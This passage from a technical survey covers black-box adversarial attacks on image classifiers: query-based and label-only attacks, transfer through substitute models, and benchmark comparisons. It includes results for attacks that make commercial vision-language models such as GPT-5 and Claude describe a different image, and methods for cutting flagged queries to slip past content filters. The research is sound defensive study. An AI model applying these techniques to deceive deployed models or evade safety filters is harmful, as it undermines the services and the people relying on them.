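3. For each colour, set the perturbation throughout the square to $\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ at random, and clip the pixels to $[0,1]$.
4. Query the model. Keep the change if the margin is the lowest so far, and otherwise undo it.
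5. Stop if the margin is negative. If not, return to line 2, using smaller squares as the search goes on.

With a budget of 10,000 queries on a 224-pixel image, the squares start 50 pixels wide and end 3 pixels wide.

The attack needs no gradient because it only compares margins. Its full-sized changes can therefore get past the earlier defence that rounds pixel values to the nearest tenth, while NES's tiny probes would usually leave the rounded image unchanged.

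Squares work well because convolutional networks process an image through small square windows. An attacker who changes a 6 by 6 block of pixels completely covers 16 windows of 3 by 3 pixels. A 3 by 12 strip has the same number of pixels but covers only ten windows, and scattered pixels cover none.

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested versions of the attack on an ordinary ImageNet network at a radius of 0.05. When they changed scattered pixels independently, the attack took 401 queries on average. Grouping the pixels into squares reduced this to 153, and using one sign per colour within each square reduced it to 73. Starting from stripes instead of random noise lowered the median from 26 queries to 11. On another network, VGG-16, the median was one query, so the stripes alone fooled it on at least half of the images where the attack succeeded.

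That radius is about three times the usual 4/255 for ImageNet, and the networks had no defence. Robust models take far more queries to attack. On the adversarially trained MNIST network by Mądry and colleagues, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 88.25%, compared with 88.13% for the best white-box attack at the time. It ran 50 times with up to 20,000 queries per run, so each image that survived took a million queries.

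### Attacks that see only the label

If the model returns only its top label, most small changes to the image do not change the output. Label-only attacks therefore usually start from an image that the model already misclassifies and move it towards the original.

Boundary Attack, introduced by Brendel and colleagues, does this by a random walk. At each step it proposes a random change that brings the image closer to the original, and keeps the change only if the model still gives a wrong label. The image therefore moves along the decision boundary. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr report in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (2023) that the attack needed more than 100,000 queries to find small perturbations reliably.

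Boundary Attack learns nothing from the proposals it rejects. HopSkipJump, the attack by Chen and colleagues, uses every answer to estimate the boundary's normal, the direction at right angles to it. Suppose the current image $x'$ is on the boundary. The attacker tests $B$ random directions $u_b$ of length 1 at a small distance $h$, and records $\phi_b = 1$ if the model misclassifies $x' + h u_b$ and $\phi_b = -1$ otherwise. The estimate is

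$$\hat v = \frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\big(\phi_b-\bar\phi\big)\,u_b ,$$

where $\bar\phi$ is the average answer. Directions that lead into the wrong class count positively and the others negatively, so the sum tends to point straight across the boundary. Subtracting the average matters when $x'$ is slightly off the boundary. Nearly all the answers are then the same, and a plain sum would mostly reflect which directions happened to come up.

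Each round of the $l_2$ attack has three parts:

1. A binary search on the line between the current image and the original finds the boundary.
2. The attacker estimates the normal there, with 100 probes in the first round and $100\sqrt t$ in round $t$.
3. The image moves along the normal into the wrong class. The first step tried is the distance to the original divided by $\sqrt t$, and the attacker halves it until the model misclassifies the result.

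If the boundary is flat, 100 yes/no answers on CIFAR-10 give an estimate with a cosine of about 0.14 to the boundary's true normal, slightly better than NES achieves with 100 queries. This works only close to the boundary, so every round starts with a binary search.

The table gives the median $l_2$ distance that each attack reached on ordinary networks after a given number of queries.

| Dataset | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
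|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| ImageNet | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |

HopSkipJump comes close to the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 0.5 in 1,000 queries, enough for about five rounds. Reaching a chosen wrong class is much harder. On ImageNet, with randomly chosen target classes, the median distance from the original image was still 10.95 after 20,000 queries.

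RayS, a label-only attack for $l_\infty$, again searches directions that point to the corners of the cube. Each direction is a list of signs, one per coordinate, and a binary search finds how far the image must move in that direction before the label changes. The attack then flips all the signs in a rectangle and tests the new direction at the old distance, which takes one query. If the model no longer makes an error there, the attack undoes the flip. If the model still makes an error, another binary search finds the new, shorter distance. On an ImageNet network, Debenedetti and colleagues found that RayS reached a distance of 8/255 with less than a tenth of the queries that HopSkipJump needed.

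### Guiding the queries with a substitute

An attacker who has a similar model, called a substitute, can compute its gradient without querying the target and use queries only to correct that gradient. One method estimates the target's gradient only within the space spanned by the gradients of several substitutes. With five substitutes, an estimate by two-sided differences takes ten queries instead of $2d$. This works only if the target's gradient has a large enough component in that space. Other methods first submit an image that fools the substitute, and start a query search only if that image doesn't fool the target.

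In *BlackboxBench*, Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) compared 29 query attacks and concluded that the best use substitute models. They ranked MCG first among attacks that use the target model's scores and CISA first among those that use only its labels.

The table shows some of BlackboxBench's results for untargeted $l_\infty$ attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. Each attack could make up to 10,000 queries per image. The paper gives a radius of 0.03, just under 8/255, for its ImageNet tests, and the CIFAR-10 tests presumably used the same. PRGF is another attack that combines scores with a substitute, and Sign Flip is a random search like RayS.

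| Attack | What it uses | Success rate | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | scores | 99.8% | 395 | 190 |
| Square Attack | scores | 98.6% | 79 | 26 |
| PRGF | scores and substitute | 100% | 244 | 1 |
| MCG | scores and substitute | 100% | 38 | 1 |
| HopSkipJump | labels | 91% | 1,906 | 1,025 |
| RayS | labels | 100% | 512 | 339 |
| Sign Flip | labels | 100% | 203 | 120 |
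| CISA | labels and substitute | 100% | 1,033 | 467 |

A median of one query means the first image submitted usually fooled the target, so much of the advantage of PRGF and MCG comes from transfer. PRGF needed many queries on the remaining images, and its average was three times that of Square Attack, which uses no substitute model. CISA also needed more queries here than RayS or Sign Flip. Its lead is clearer in $l_2$, where it succeeded on every image with an average of 256 queries. HopSkipJump averaged 2,692 in that test, and Boundary Attack succeeded on only 5% of the images.

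*TransferBench*, a newer benchmark, found less support for combining the two approaches. It covers 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, including robust targets and different choices of substitute, and compares attacks based on several substitutes with simpler ones that never query the target. Refining the attack with queries brought little or no benefit. The two benchmarks make different comparisons, and a combined attack can beat a query attack that has no substitute even if the queries add little to a good transfer attack.

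*Random Logit Scaling* (2026) contrasts powerful score-based attacks that need dozens of queries with label-only attacks that need thousands. The gap can be smaller in $l_\infty$, as with RayS and Sign Flip. Targeted attacks need more queries in both groups. With up to 100,000 queries allowed on the same network, Square Attack averaged 605 queries and RayS averaged 1,982.

The radius affects an attack's success rate as much as the method does. Zheng and colleagues varied the radius for score-based attacks and found that none succeeded on more than 31% of images at 1/255. At 32/255, NES succeeded on 79% and all the others on 100%.

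BlackboxBench also lists success rates of up to 95.6% against adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. These are hard to reconcile with RobustBench, where networks of the same design keep about 60% accuracy under AutoAttack at a radius of 8/255. BlackboxBench may have used a larger radius or counted successes differently, so its figures are poor evidence that query attacks defeat adversarial training.

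### What a query count leaves out

Average query counts usually cover only successful attacks, so, like average distances, they can hide failures. At an $l_2$ radius of 5 on one ImageNet network, the SimBA attack averaged 651 queries and Square Attack 1,100, but SimBA failed on 35.5% of the images and Square Attack on 7.1%. On the images where these two and a third attack all succeeded, SimBA averaged 647 queries and Square Attack 352. Query counts also exclude the work of training a substitute model.

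Queries can differ in cost too. Debenedetti and colleagues consider a filter for forbidden images, where submitting a harmless picture costs almost nothing but a flagged one may get the account suspended. They propose the measure

$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}}\,c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}}\,c_{\text{flagged}},$$

where $c_0$ is the basic cost of a query and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ the much larger extra cost of a flagged one. To apply it to ImageNet, they counted a query as flagged if the model still gave the original label. The table gives the median number of queries needed to reach an $l_2$ distance of 10 or an $l_\infty$ distance of 8/255.

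| Norm | Attack | All queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| $l_2$ | Boundary Attack | 4,555 | 3,843 (84%) |
| $l_2$ | HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 (54%) |
| $l_\infty$ | HopSkipJump | 3,591 | 1,789 (50%) |
| $l_\infty$ | RayS | 328 | 244 (74%) |

They then redesigned several attacks to replace flagged queries with unflagged ones. For RayS, the number of flagged queries fell by a factor of 2.1 to 2.5, while unflagged queries rose by a factor of 2.1 to 3.4. The tradeoff was much worse for the $l_2$ version of HopSkipJump, which needed 350 to 1,400 times as many unflagged queries to reduce the flagged ones by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8. Even the improved attacks may be conspicuous, since *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender.

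Query attacks submit many slightly different copies of one picture, so a service can also look for them by watching for runs of similar inputs, whatever label each one receives. Chen and colleagues noted in 2019 that a system could filter out such runs as fraud, which would first affect the attacks that need the most queries.

Another defence adds a little random noise to every input, so the attacker cannot tell whether a change in the output came from the perturbation or the noise. In BlackboxBench's $l_\infty$ tests against this defence, Square Attack still succeeded on 81.2% of images and HopSkipJump on 49%, but Square Attack's average number of queries rose to 735. An attacker with the weights could average over the noise, so the defence mainly protects models whose weights are secret.

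Results on research models may therefore be a poor guide to results on commercial services. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* notes that recent papers report success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries. It finds that direct attacks on cloud services are less effective than those papers suggest, and attributes the gap to several common mistakes in how the papers measure efficiency.

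## Attacking through a substitute model

A transfer attack, which uses a perturbation computed on one model against another, has three steps:

1. Get a substitute, either by downloading a public model for a similar task or by training one.
2. Compute a perturbation on the substitute, usually with a variant of PGD.
3. Submit the perturbed image to the target once.

The attacker learns nothing about the target before submitting the image, so it makes sense to use the whole radius and aim for a confident error on the substitute. A minimum-norm perturbation stops just past the substitute's decision boundary, and the target's boundary may lie slightly further away. If the attempt fails, the attacker can still use the substitute to guide queries to the target. Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto (2022), in *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy*, fooled an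 ImageNet network this way with a median of six queries.

### Early results

In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues found that perturbations often transferred between MNIST networks with different architectures, and even between networks trained on separate halves of the training data. In 2016 Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow reported transfer between different kinds of model, such as neural networks, support vector machines and decision trees. A 2017 paper by Papernot and a larger group showed that the attacker does not need the target's training data. They sent the target a small set of inputs, trained a substitute on its answers, and used the substitute to choose more inputs to send.

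Also in 2016, Yanpei Liu and colleagues found that untargeted perturbations transferred easily between ImageNet networks, but targeted ones almost never produced the intended label on the second network. An untargeted attack can push the image out of its class in many directions, while a targeted attack has to reach the region of one particular class out of 1,000, which two networks may place differently. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) adds that differences in training settings reduce targeted transfer more than untargeted transfer. Liu and colleagues got many more targeted perturbations to transfer by attacking several substitutes at once.

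### Overfitting to the substitute

An attack that works better on the substitute can work worse on the target. The clearest figures come from *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and tested most of them under the same conditions. The tests used 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs, an $l_\infty$ radius of 16/255 and a step size of 1.6/255, with ten steps for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones. This radius is common in transfer studies but is four times the usual one for ImageNet. The usual substitute was ResNet-50, a convolutional network.

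PGD without a random start fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% of the images, but it fooled three other convolutional networks on only 29.3% on average. FGSM fooled ResNet-50 on 49.2% and the other three on 45.2%. Every extra step fits the perturbation more closely to the substitute's gradient, including details that no other model shares. This resembles overfitting, but here the attacker trains the perturbation, and the substitutes serve as the training data.

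The simplest remedy is momentum. MI-FGSM, which Dong and colleagues introduced, adds up the gradients from all the steps so far and follows the sign of the total:

$$g^{(k+1)} = \mu\, g^{(k)} + \frac{\nabla_x L(x+\delta^{(k)},\,y)}{\|\nabla_x L(x+\delta^{(k)},\,y)\|_1},$$

$$\delta^{(k+1)} = \Pi\big(\delta^{(k)} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(g^{(k+1)})\big).$$

Dividing by the $l_1$ norm puts every gradient on the same scale, and $\mu$ is usually 1, so old gradients keep their full weight. Suppose the rescaled gradient for one pixel is 3, 2, −1 and 2 (in some small unit) over four steps. PGD raises the pixel's value at every step except the third, where it lowers it. MI-FGSM uses the running totals, which are 3, 5, 4 and 6, so it raises the value every time. The one negative gradient, which may be specific to the substitute at that point, no longer reverses the movement. Momentum raised average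 success on the three other convolutional networks from 29.3% to 49.6%.

### Varied inputs and averaged gradients

Another way to avoid the substitute's quirks is to average the gradient over $n$ altered copies of the image:

$$\bar g = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x L\big(T_i(x+\delta),\,y\big).$$

Each $T_i$ is a random change, such as resizing the image and padding the edges, shifting it by a few pixels or adding a little noise. As in the smoothing attack on k-winners-take-all networks, the attacker supplies the randomness. A perturbation that works only when every pixel is exactly aligned does badly on the altered copies, so the average favours perturbations that don't depend on exact alignment.

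Random resizing, even with a single copy per step, raised success on four vision transformers from 22.8% with momentum alone to 40.5%. Blurring the gradient has nearly the same effect as averaging it over many shifted copies, but requires computing only one gradient. In tests by Wang and colleagues, blurring did not help on the other convolutional networks, but it raised success against diffusion purification from 13.3% to 32.3%.

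Averaging over noise leads the search towards broad regions of high loss. The target's loss surface differs somewhat from the substitute's, so a narrow peak on the substitute may be missing from the target, but a broad one probably still overlaps with a region of high loss there. MEF, an attack that looks for broad regions by testing the worst points nearby, fooled the four transformers on 81.6% of the images.

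Averaging matters particularly when the substitute is a vision transformer, because it cuts the image into fixed patches and a small shift changes the content of every patch. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, compared the gradients for two overlapping crops of the same image. Once the overlap fell below 80%, the cosine between the gradients was under 0.1. If the gradient of a single crop has variance $\sigma^2$ and the deviations of different crops have an average correlation of $\rho$, the variance after averaging $K$ crops is at most

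$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\rho\,\sigma^2 .$$

With ten crops and a correlation of 0.1, the bound is 19% of the original variance. More crops can't bring it below 10%, so there is little point in using hundreds.

### Attacking features

The attacker can also target the substitute's internal features instead of its class scores. Networks for the same task may detect similar shapes and textures even if their last layers use them differently. One such attack, FIA, blanks out random parts of the image many times and averages the gradient with respect to each feature. It uses the average to find the features that matter for the true class regardless of small details, then suppresses them.

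Using an unusual objective is less dependable than the other approaches. Wang and colleagues tested 17 attacks that do this, most of them based on features. The best had an average success rate of 71.6%, but six did worse than momentum alone, which had a rate of 38.3%.

### Several substitutes at once

With $T$ substitutes, the attacker can maximise the average loss:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \frac1T\sum_{i=1}^{T} L\big(f_i(x+\delta),\,y\big).$$

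Alternatively, the attacker averages the logits first and computes one loss from the result:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ L\Big(\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^{T} z_i(x+\delta),\,y\Big),$$

where $z_i$ is the list of logits from substitute $i$.

The choice of what to average affects which substitute has the most influence on the attack. Suppose there are two classes and two substitutes. The first substitute already misclassifies the image, with a margin of −6, and the second classifies it correctly, with a margin of 2. If the attacker averages the losses, lowering the first margin slightly raises the average about eight times as much as lowering the second by the same amount, so the attack mostly targets the model it has already fooled. Averaging the logits gives both margins equal weight. Averaging the probabilities, as Yanpei Liu and colleagues did in 2016, gives the second margin about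 43 times as much weight as the first.

Using more substitutes takes more time and memory, so most papers use fewer than five. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, got around this limit by drawing four substitutes at random from a pool of 20 at each step. Over ten steps, the attack uses about 18 of the 20. The table gives the average success rate on eight target models at a perturbation bound of 16/255, with momentum and averaged logits.

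| Substitutes | Average success | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| The same 4 at every step | 72.6% | 1 |
| A new random 4 at every step | 88.4% | 1 |
| All 20 at every step | 93.2% | 5 |

The random draw also beat four more elaborate ensemble methods. The best of these reached 80.4% and took 93 minutes for 1,000 images, while the random draw took six. When Yang and colleagues enlarged the pool to 40, success rose, but more slowly after the first 20.

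Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, went up to 64 substitutes. Their attacks were targeted, with a radius of 8/255, and success on the target model followed

$$\text{success} = \alpha \log T + C .$$

Each doubling of the number of substitutes therefore adds the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If one substitute gives 10% and each doubling adds 8 points, 64 substitutes give 58%. The formula must fail for large enough ensembles, since success can't exceed 100%. $C$ depends on the target class and other settings, and $\alpha$ depends mostly on the target model. With few substitutes, the results varied widely depending on which models were chosen. As the ensemble grew, the perturbations also began to look like the target object, so part of the extra success may come from adding faint features of that object to the image.

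Liu and colleagues report that ordinary momentum fails in large ensembles because the substitutes' gradients point in unrelated directions. With 30 substitutes, the average gradient was close to zero and the search stalled. They therefore used CWA, an optimiser that favours directions shared by the substitutes' gradients. But ordinary momentum worked well with all 20 substitutes in the tests by Yang and colleagues, and in the 2026 benchmark CWA did worse than simple averaging over four substitutes (59.7% against 66.8%). Both of those tests were untargeted and allowed twice the radius that Liu and colleagues used, so conflict between gradients may mainly be a problem for harder attacks.

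### Between convolutional networks and transformers

Wang and colleagues sort transfer attacks into six classes. The table gives the average success of the best attack in each class over 13 models: four convolutional networks, four transformers and five defended models.

| Class | What it changes | Best average |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | how the attack combines gradients | 77.5% |
| Input transformation | the image before each gradient | 91.2% |
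| Objective | the loss, often to use features | 71.6% |
| Generation | trains a network to output perturbations | 75.1% |
| Model-related | the substitute's weights or its backward pass | 86.4% |
| Ensemble | the number of substitutes | 74.1% |

These averages include the substitutes themselves. The ensemble attacks used four of the 13 models as substitutes, which raises their average compared with attacks that used only one. An attacker can combine several of the classes in the table.

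The next table shows averages over the undefended models of each type, excluding the substitute. TGR and LL2S are attacks designed for transformers. OPS, the best attack in the benchmark, combines random transformations with random noise.

| Substitute | Attack | Other convolutional networks | Other transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | PGD, no random start | 29.3% | 12.3% |
| ResNet-50 | Momentum | 49.6% | 22.8% |
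| ResNet-50 | Momentum and random resizing | 64.8% | 40.5% |
| ResNet-50 | MEF | 93.6% | 81.6% |
| ResNet-50 | OPS | 98.7% | 94.8% |
| Vision transformer | TGR | 68.9% | 68.5% |
| Vision transformer | LL2S | 84.3% | 85.8% |

Perturbations made on ResNet-50 with simple attacks fool a transformer less than half as often as they fool another convolutional network. With the best attacks, the two rates are nearly equal. Perturbations made on the transformer fool both types of model about equally often, but the two halves of the table use different attacks, so this doesn't prove that transformers make better substitutes.

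Targeted attacks now also transfer from a single substitute, at least at this radius. L2T, which learns which image transformations to combine at each step, produced the target label on 83% of images for the other convolutional networks and 74% for the transformers. Simple averaging over four substitutes produced it on fewer than 1% of images for each transformer. L2T succeeded on only 0.2% of images against an adversarially trained network.

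### Errors in transfer studies

Many papers compare a new attack only with weak older ones. In the benchmark, VMI-FGSM averaged 52.7%, but two later gradient-based attacks, AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, reached only 36.3% and 39.9%. AI-FGTM did worse than plain momentum, which reached 38.3%. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern among attacks that transform the image, some of which had been compared only with gradient-based attacks.

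Comparing attacks at unequal radii can hide the difference between them. In *A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization* (2025), a conventional attack on ResNet-50 transferred to another convolutional network on 5% of images at 4/255, 15% at 8/255 and 43% at 16/255. The paper reports 100% for its own attack, which has no fixed radius, and matches the two attacks by a measure of visual similarity instead of by radius. This comparison may be reasonable for attackers who care about appearance, but it does not show which attack is stronger within a given radius. Zheng and colleagues found that several attacks on features need a larger radius than others to do well, so a ranking at 16/255 may not hold at 4/255.

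Transfer also depends on the attack's other settings. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022), a large study of commercial vision services, says that its conclusions about attacks apply only to the settings it used. It ran the Carlini–Wagner attack with a confidence setting of zero, so the attack stopped as soon as the substitute scored the wrong class highest. Adversarial examples made with a higher setting, which requires a larger lead, might have transferred better.

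*Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019) notes that saving the image also rounds its pixel values, which can restore the correct label. Wang and colleagues recommend saving every image in a standard format before testing it. They also recommend using the current public ResNet weights, which are more robust than the old ones. Finally, they ask authors to report computing time, because many newer attacks gain their advantage by computing many more gradients.

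Their own benchmark can overstate an attack's success because it counts any wrong answer from the target, even if the target would have misclassified the unmodified photograph. The adversarially trained network misclassified about 40% of images under each of FGSM, PGD and momentum. These attacks differ much more in their success against other targets, so most of the errors here are probably mistakes the network would make without an attack. Counting only images that the target normally classifies correctly would exclude them.

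### Robust and half-trained substitutes

*Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (2020) found that attacks transfer better from substitutes taken partway through training than from fully trained ones. Testing a model against attacks made on a fully trained second copy of it, as a defender might, can therefore make the model look much safer than it is. The paper also found that choosing a good substitute helped more than choosing a newer attack.

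Adversarially trained networks also make good substitutes. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, trained 36 network designs adversarially and compared them with ordinarily trained versions. To test transfer, they used both versions of four small designs as substitutes and both versions of eight larger ones as targets. The test used 2,000 ImageNet photographs and a radius of 16/255. The table shows the targets' average accuracy under attack, so lower numbers mean better transfer.

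| Substitute | Adversarially trained target | Ordinary target |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Ordinary | 48.1% | 32.9% |

Adversarially trained networks usually make more mistakes on unmodified images, but that cannot explain the 13.2% accuracy, because the same targets still classified 48.1% of images correctly when the perturbations came from ordinary substitutes. When the substitute and target were both adversarially trained convolutional networks, accuracy fell to 9.0%. Zheng and colleagues likewise found that perturbations transfer better between models trained in the same way. Here, however, the adversarially trained substitutes were also slightly better than ordinary ones against ordinary targets.

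Awad and colleagues conclude that publishing robust models could help people attack other models. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because their attack, MIG, averaged only 47.9% in the 2026 benchmark, and a better one might make ordinary substitutes more competitive. They also used a far larger radius than is customary for ImageNet, so their result does not mean that adversarial training fails at the usual radii.

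### Commercial vision-language models

A vision-language model answers questions about an image in words, so the attacker has no list of class scores to work with. Most of these attacks use image encoders as substitutes, often from CLIP or similar models. An encoder $\phi$ turns an image into a list of numbers, and the attacker makes the photograph resemble another image $x_t$ in that form:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \frac1T\sum_{i=1}^{T}\cos\big(\phi_i(x+\delta),\ \phi_i(x_t)\big).$$

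If the attack transfers, the target describes $x_t$ when someone asks what the photograph shows. This is a targeted attack and a demanding one.

Attacks transfer only partly, even between encoders. In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), an attack that succeeded on 82% of images for a CLIP encoder succeeded on 52% for EVA-CLIP, 45% for SigLIP and 39% for InternViT, figures the paper describes as rounded and preliminary. Against GPT-4o, the paper's success rate was 13% or 16% with one substitute model, 41% with two and 45% with four. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) also found that direct transfer was weaker on commercial models, and added several substitutes and varied inputs when testing on them.

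The radius makes a large difference here too. With 12 CLIP encoders, Liu and colleagues got GPT-4o to mention a cat in 58% of descriptions at a radius of 8/255 and in 99% at 16/255. For a car, the figures were 22% and 52%.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, tested newer models with the prompt "Describe this image." Their attack, VISTA, first covers parts of the photograph and asks an open model, Qwen3-VL, to describe what remains. It then computes a perturbation on eight encoders, concentrating it where covering the image changed the description most. The table shows how often the attack succeeded on 100 image pairs at 16/255, with no queries to the target before the final test.

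| Attack | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM, best of three substitutes | 4% | 2% | 3% |
| M-Attack | 96% | 81% | 9% |
| FOA-Attack | 92% | 84% | 20% |
| VISTA | 93% | 81% | 64% |

The last three attacks perform too similarly on GPT-5 and Gemini to be ranked using 100 images. VISTA has a clear advantage on Claude. Giving Claude extra time to reason before answering lowered VISTA's success rate only to 60%.

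These rates depend on a fairly lenient definition of success. A language model compared the description of the attacked photograph with the description of $x_t$, and a similarity of 0.3 out of 1 counted as a success. People agreed with the model's judgment on 93.7% of 300 samples, so most successes were real, but the descriptions often matched $x_t$ only partly. All three keywords chosen for $x_t$ appeared in 19% of GPT-5's answers under VISTA, 16% of Gemini's and 10% of Claude's.

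Zhao and colleagues improve M-Attack by averaging gradients over several crops and by adding images similar to $x_t$ as extra goals. On still newer models, these changes raised the success rate from 40% to 60% for GPT-6 Astra, from 40% to 61% for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 85% to 97% for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

Together, the two papers seem to show that GPT models have become harder to fool and Claude models much easier, with M-Attack's success rate rising from 9% of images for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 85% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. But each group ran M-Attack itself, and differences in image preparation or scoring could account for part of that rise. A fair comparison would test both Claude models on the same attacked images.

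## Why perturbations work on models they were not made for

A transfer attack never uses the target's gradient, yet it often raises the target's loss. Close to an image $x$ that loss is almost linear, so a perturbation raises it by about $\delta^\top g_T$, where $g_T$ is the target's loss gradient at $x$. The attacker only has the substitute's gradient, $g_S$. For an $l_2$ bound, the best single step on the substitute is $\delta = \varepsilon\, g_S/\|g_S\|_2$, and its effect on the target is

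$$\Delta L \approx \varepsilon\,\frac{g_S^\top g_T}{\|g_S\|_2} = \varepsilon\,\|g_T\|_2\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. A white-box attacker has $\cos\theta = 1$, so the cosine is the share of the white-box rise that the transfer attack keeps.

In the earlier example, the target gradient is $(0.6,\ -0.2,\ 0.3)$. A substitute gradient of $(0.3,\ 0.6,\ 0.2)$ has the same length, 0.7, and its cosine with the target gradient is 0.24. An $l_2$ step of size $\varepsilon = 0.1$ along the substitute gradient raises the target's loss by 0.017, compared with 0.07 for a white-box step. The $l_\infty$ attack does better here because it depends only on the signs of the gradient, and two of the three agree. It raises the loss by 0.07 out of a possible 0.11.

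A perturbation can transfer even if its cosine with the shortest direction to the target model's decision boundary is modest, because misclassified points lie so close to most images. If the boundary is flat and 0.1 away, a step with a cosine of 0.25 reaches it at a length of 0.4, within the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 0.5.

The formula also explains why attacking several substitutes helps. Suppose every model's gradient has a shared part of length 3 and a private part of length 4, and all these parts are perpendicular. The cosine between any two models' gradients is then $9/25 = 0.36$. Averaging the gradients of four substitutes halves the length of the private part and raises the cosine with the target's gradient to 0.50. More substitutes cannot raise it above 0.6, because the target's gradient also has a private part.

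### Gradient size, alignment and smoothness

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived this formula and tested it on classifiers that distinguish the MNIST digits 8 and 9. They used simpler and more complex versions of support vector machines, logistic and ridge classifiers, small neural networks and random forests. They trained the substitutes and targets on separate sets of 5,900 digits.

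The formula implies that a target with a longer gradient is more vulnerable, whichever substitute the attacker uses. Among the models with usable gradients, the simpler version of each type had shorter gradients and made fewer errors under white-box attack. Gradient length did not reliably predict vulnerability across different types of model. One logistic classifier had the longest gradient of all but was not the most vulnerable, perhaps because multiplying a model's scores by ten lengthens the gradient tenfold without moving the boundary.

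As predicted, the higher the cosine between two models' gradients on unmodified digits, the more alike their perturbations were and the closer the transfer attack came to the white-box error rate. Researchers can compute this cosine without running an attack, but it requires the target's gradient, which an attacker may not have.

A third factor is how much the substitute's loss changes with retraining on a fresh sample of data. If it changes a lot, the attack may find a loss peak that exists only in that copy. Simpler substitutes varied less and transferred better, and those trained on a fifth of the data transferred about as well. This fits the earlier results on undertrained and adversarially trained substitutes, although Awad and colleagues attribute the success of adversarially trained substitutes to robust features that such models share.

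Random forests have no useful gradient, so the formula does not cover them, yet small perturbations made for most other models fooled them. One tree tested whether a pixel was brighter than 0.002, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. An $l_2$ attack changes almost every pixel, so it is likely to change the result of at least one such test. Forests were much harder to fool in a malware test where the attacker could add at most 30 features to a program. Some perturbations can therefore transfer without any deep similarity between the models if the target is fragile.

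### How many directions two models share

*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) counts the mutually perpendicular directions that fool a model. The squared cosines between a gradient and a set of such directions cannot add up to more than 1. If a direction needs a cosine of at least $\alpha$ to cause an error, at most $1/\alpha^2$ of them can do so. For a flat boundary at distance $r$ and a perturbation radius of $\varepsilon$, the limit is $(\varepsilon/r)^2$, or 25 if $r = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 5$.

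They used that radius on two pairs of MNIST networks. The last column covers random perturbations within the space that the directions span.

| Networks | Directions that fool the first | Directions that also fool the second | Random mixtures that fool the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.3 | 24.9 | 89% |
| Convolutional | 15.2 | 2.2 | 63% |

The figure of 25 shared dimensions, often treated as the whole result, depends heavily on the perturbation radius and the models' design. A radius of 5 is large for MNIST, where an image of a 7 can be only 3.21 from an image of a 9. The convolutional networks shared about two dimensions, but a one-step attack still transferred between them 68% of the time.

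Tramèr and colleagues also moved digits along straight lines and recorded where each model's prediction changed. In the adversarial direction, one network's decision boundary was on average 1.64 from the starting digit, and a second network's boundary was only 0.32 from the first. The gap was 0.63 when the second network had been trained with an early form of adversarial training. A perturbation of length 5 easily crosses both boundaries. The boundaries were also close together in random directions and in directions toward digits of another class, so the similarity is not limited to adversarial directions. Support vector machines were an exception, with much larger gaps in the directions computed by attacking them.

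### One perturbation for many images

In 2017 Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues described universal perturbations, which transfer between images as well as models. Adding a single such perturbation to many photographs can make a network misclassify most of them. The first-order argument also applies across images. If the gradients at many images share a component, a step along it raises the loss on all of them.

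Tramèr and colleagues made similar perturbations without using any model. They subtracted the average image of a 7 from the average image of a 3, scaled the difference to an $l_2$ norm of 4, and used it to push every 3 towards the 7s and every 7 towards the 3s. Each class therefore has its own perturbation, in opposite directions, rather than sharing a universal one.

| Model | Accuracy on ordinary digits | Accuracy on shifted digits |
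|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

People could still read the shifted digits, though some showed the other digit faintly in the background. Every accurate linear or quadratic classifier found for this task relied on the difference between the two averages, so the same shift works on all of them. The proof does not extend to the convolutional network, whose features preserve this direction less well.

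### A dataset on which transfer fails

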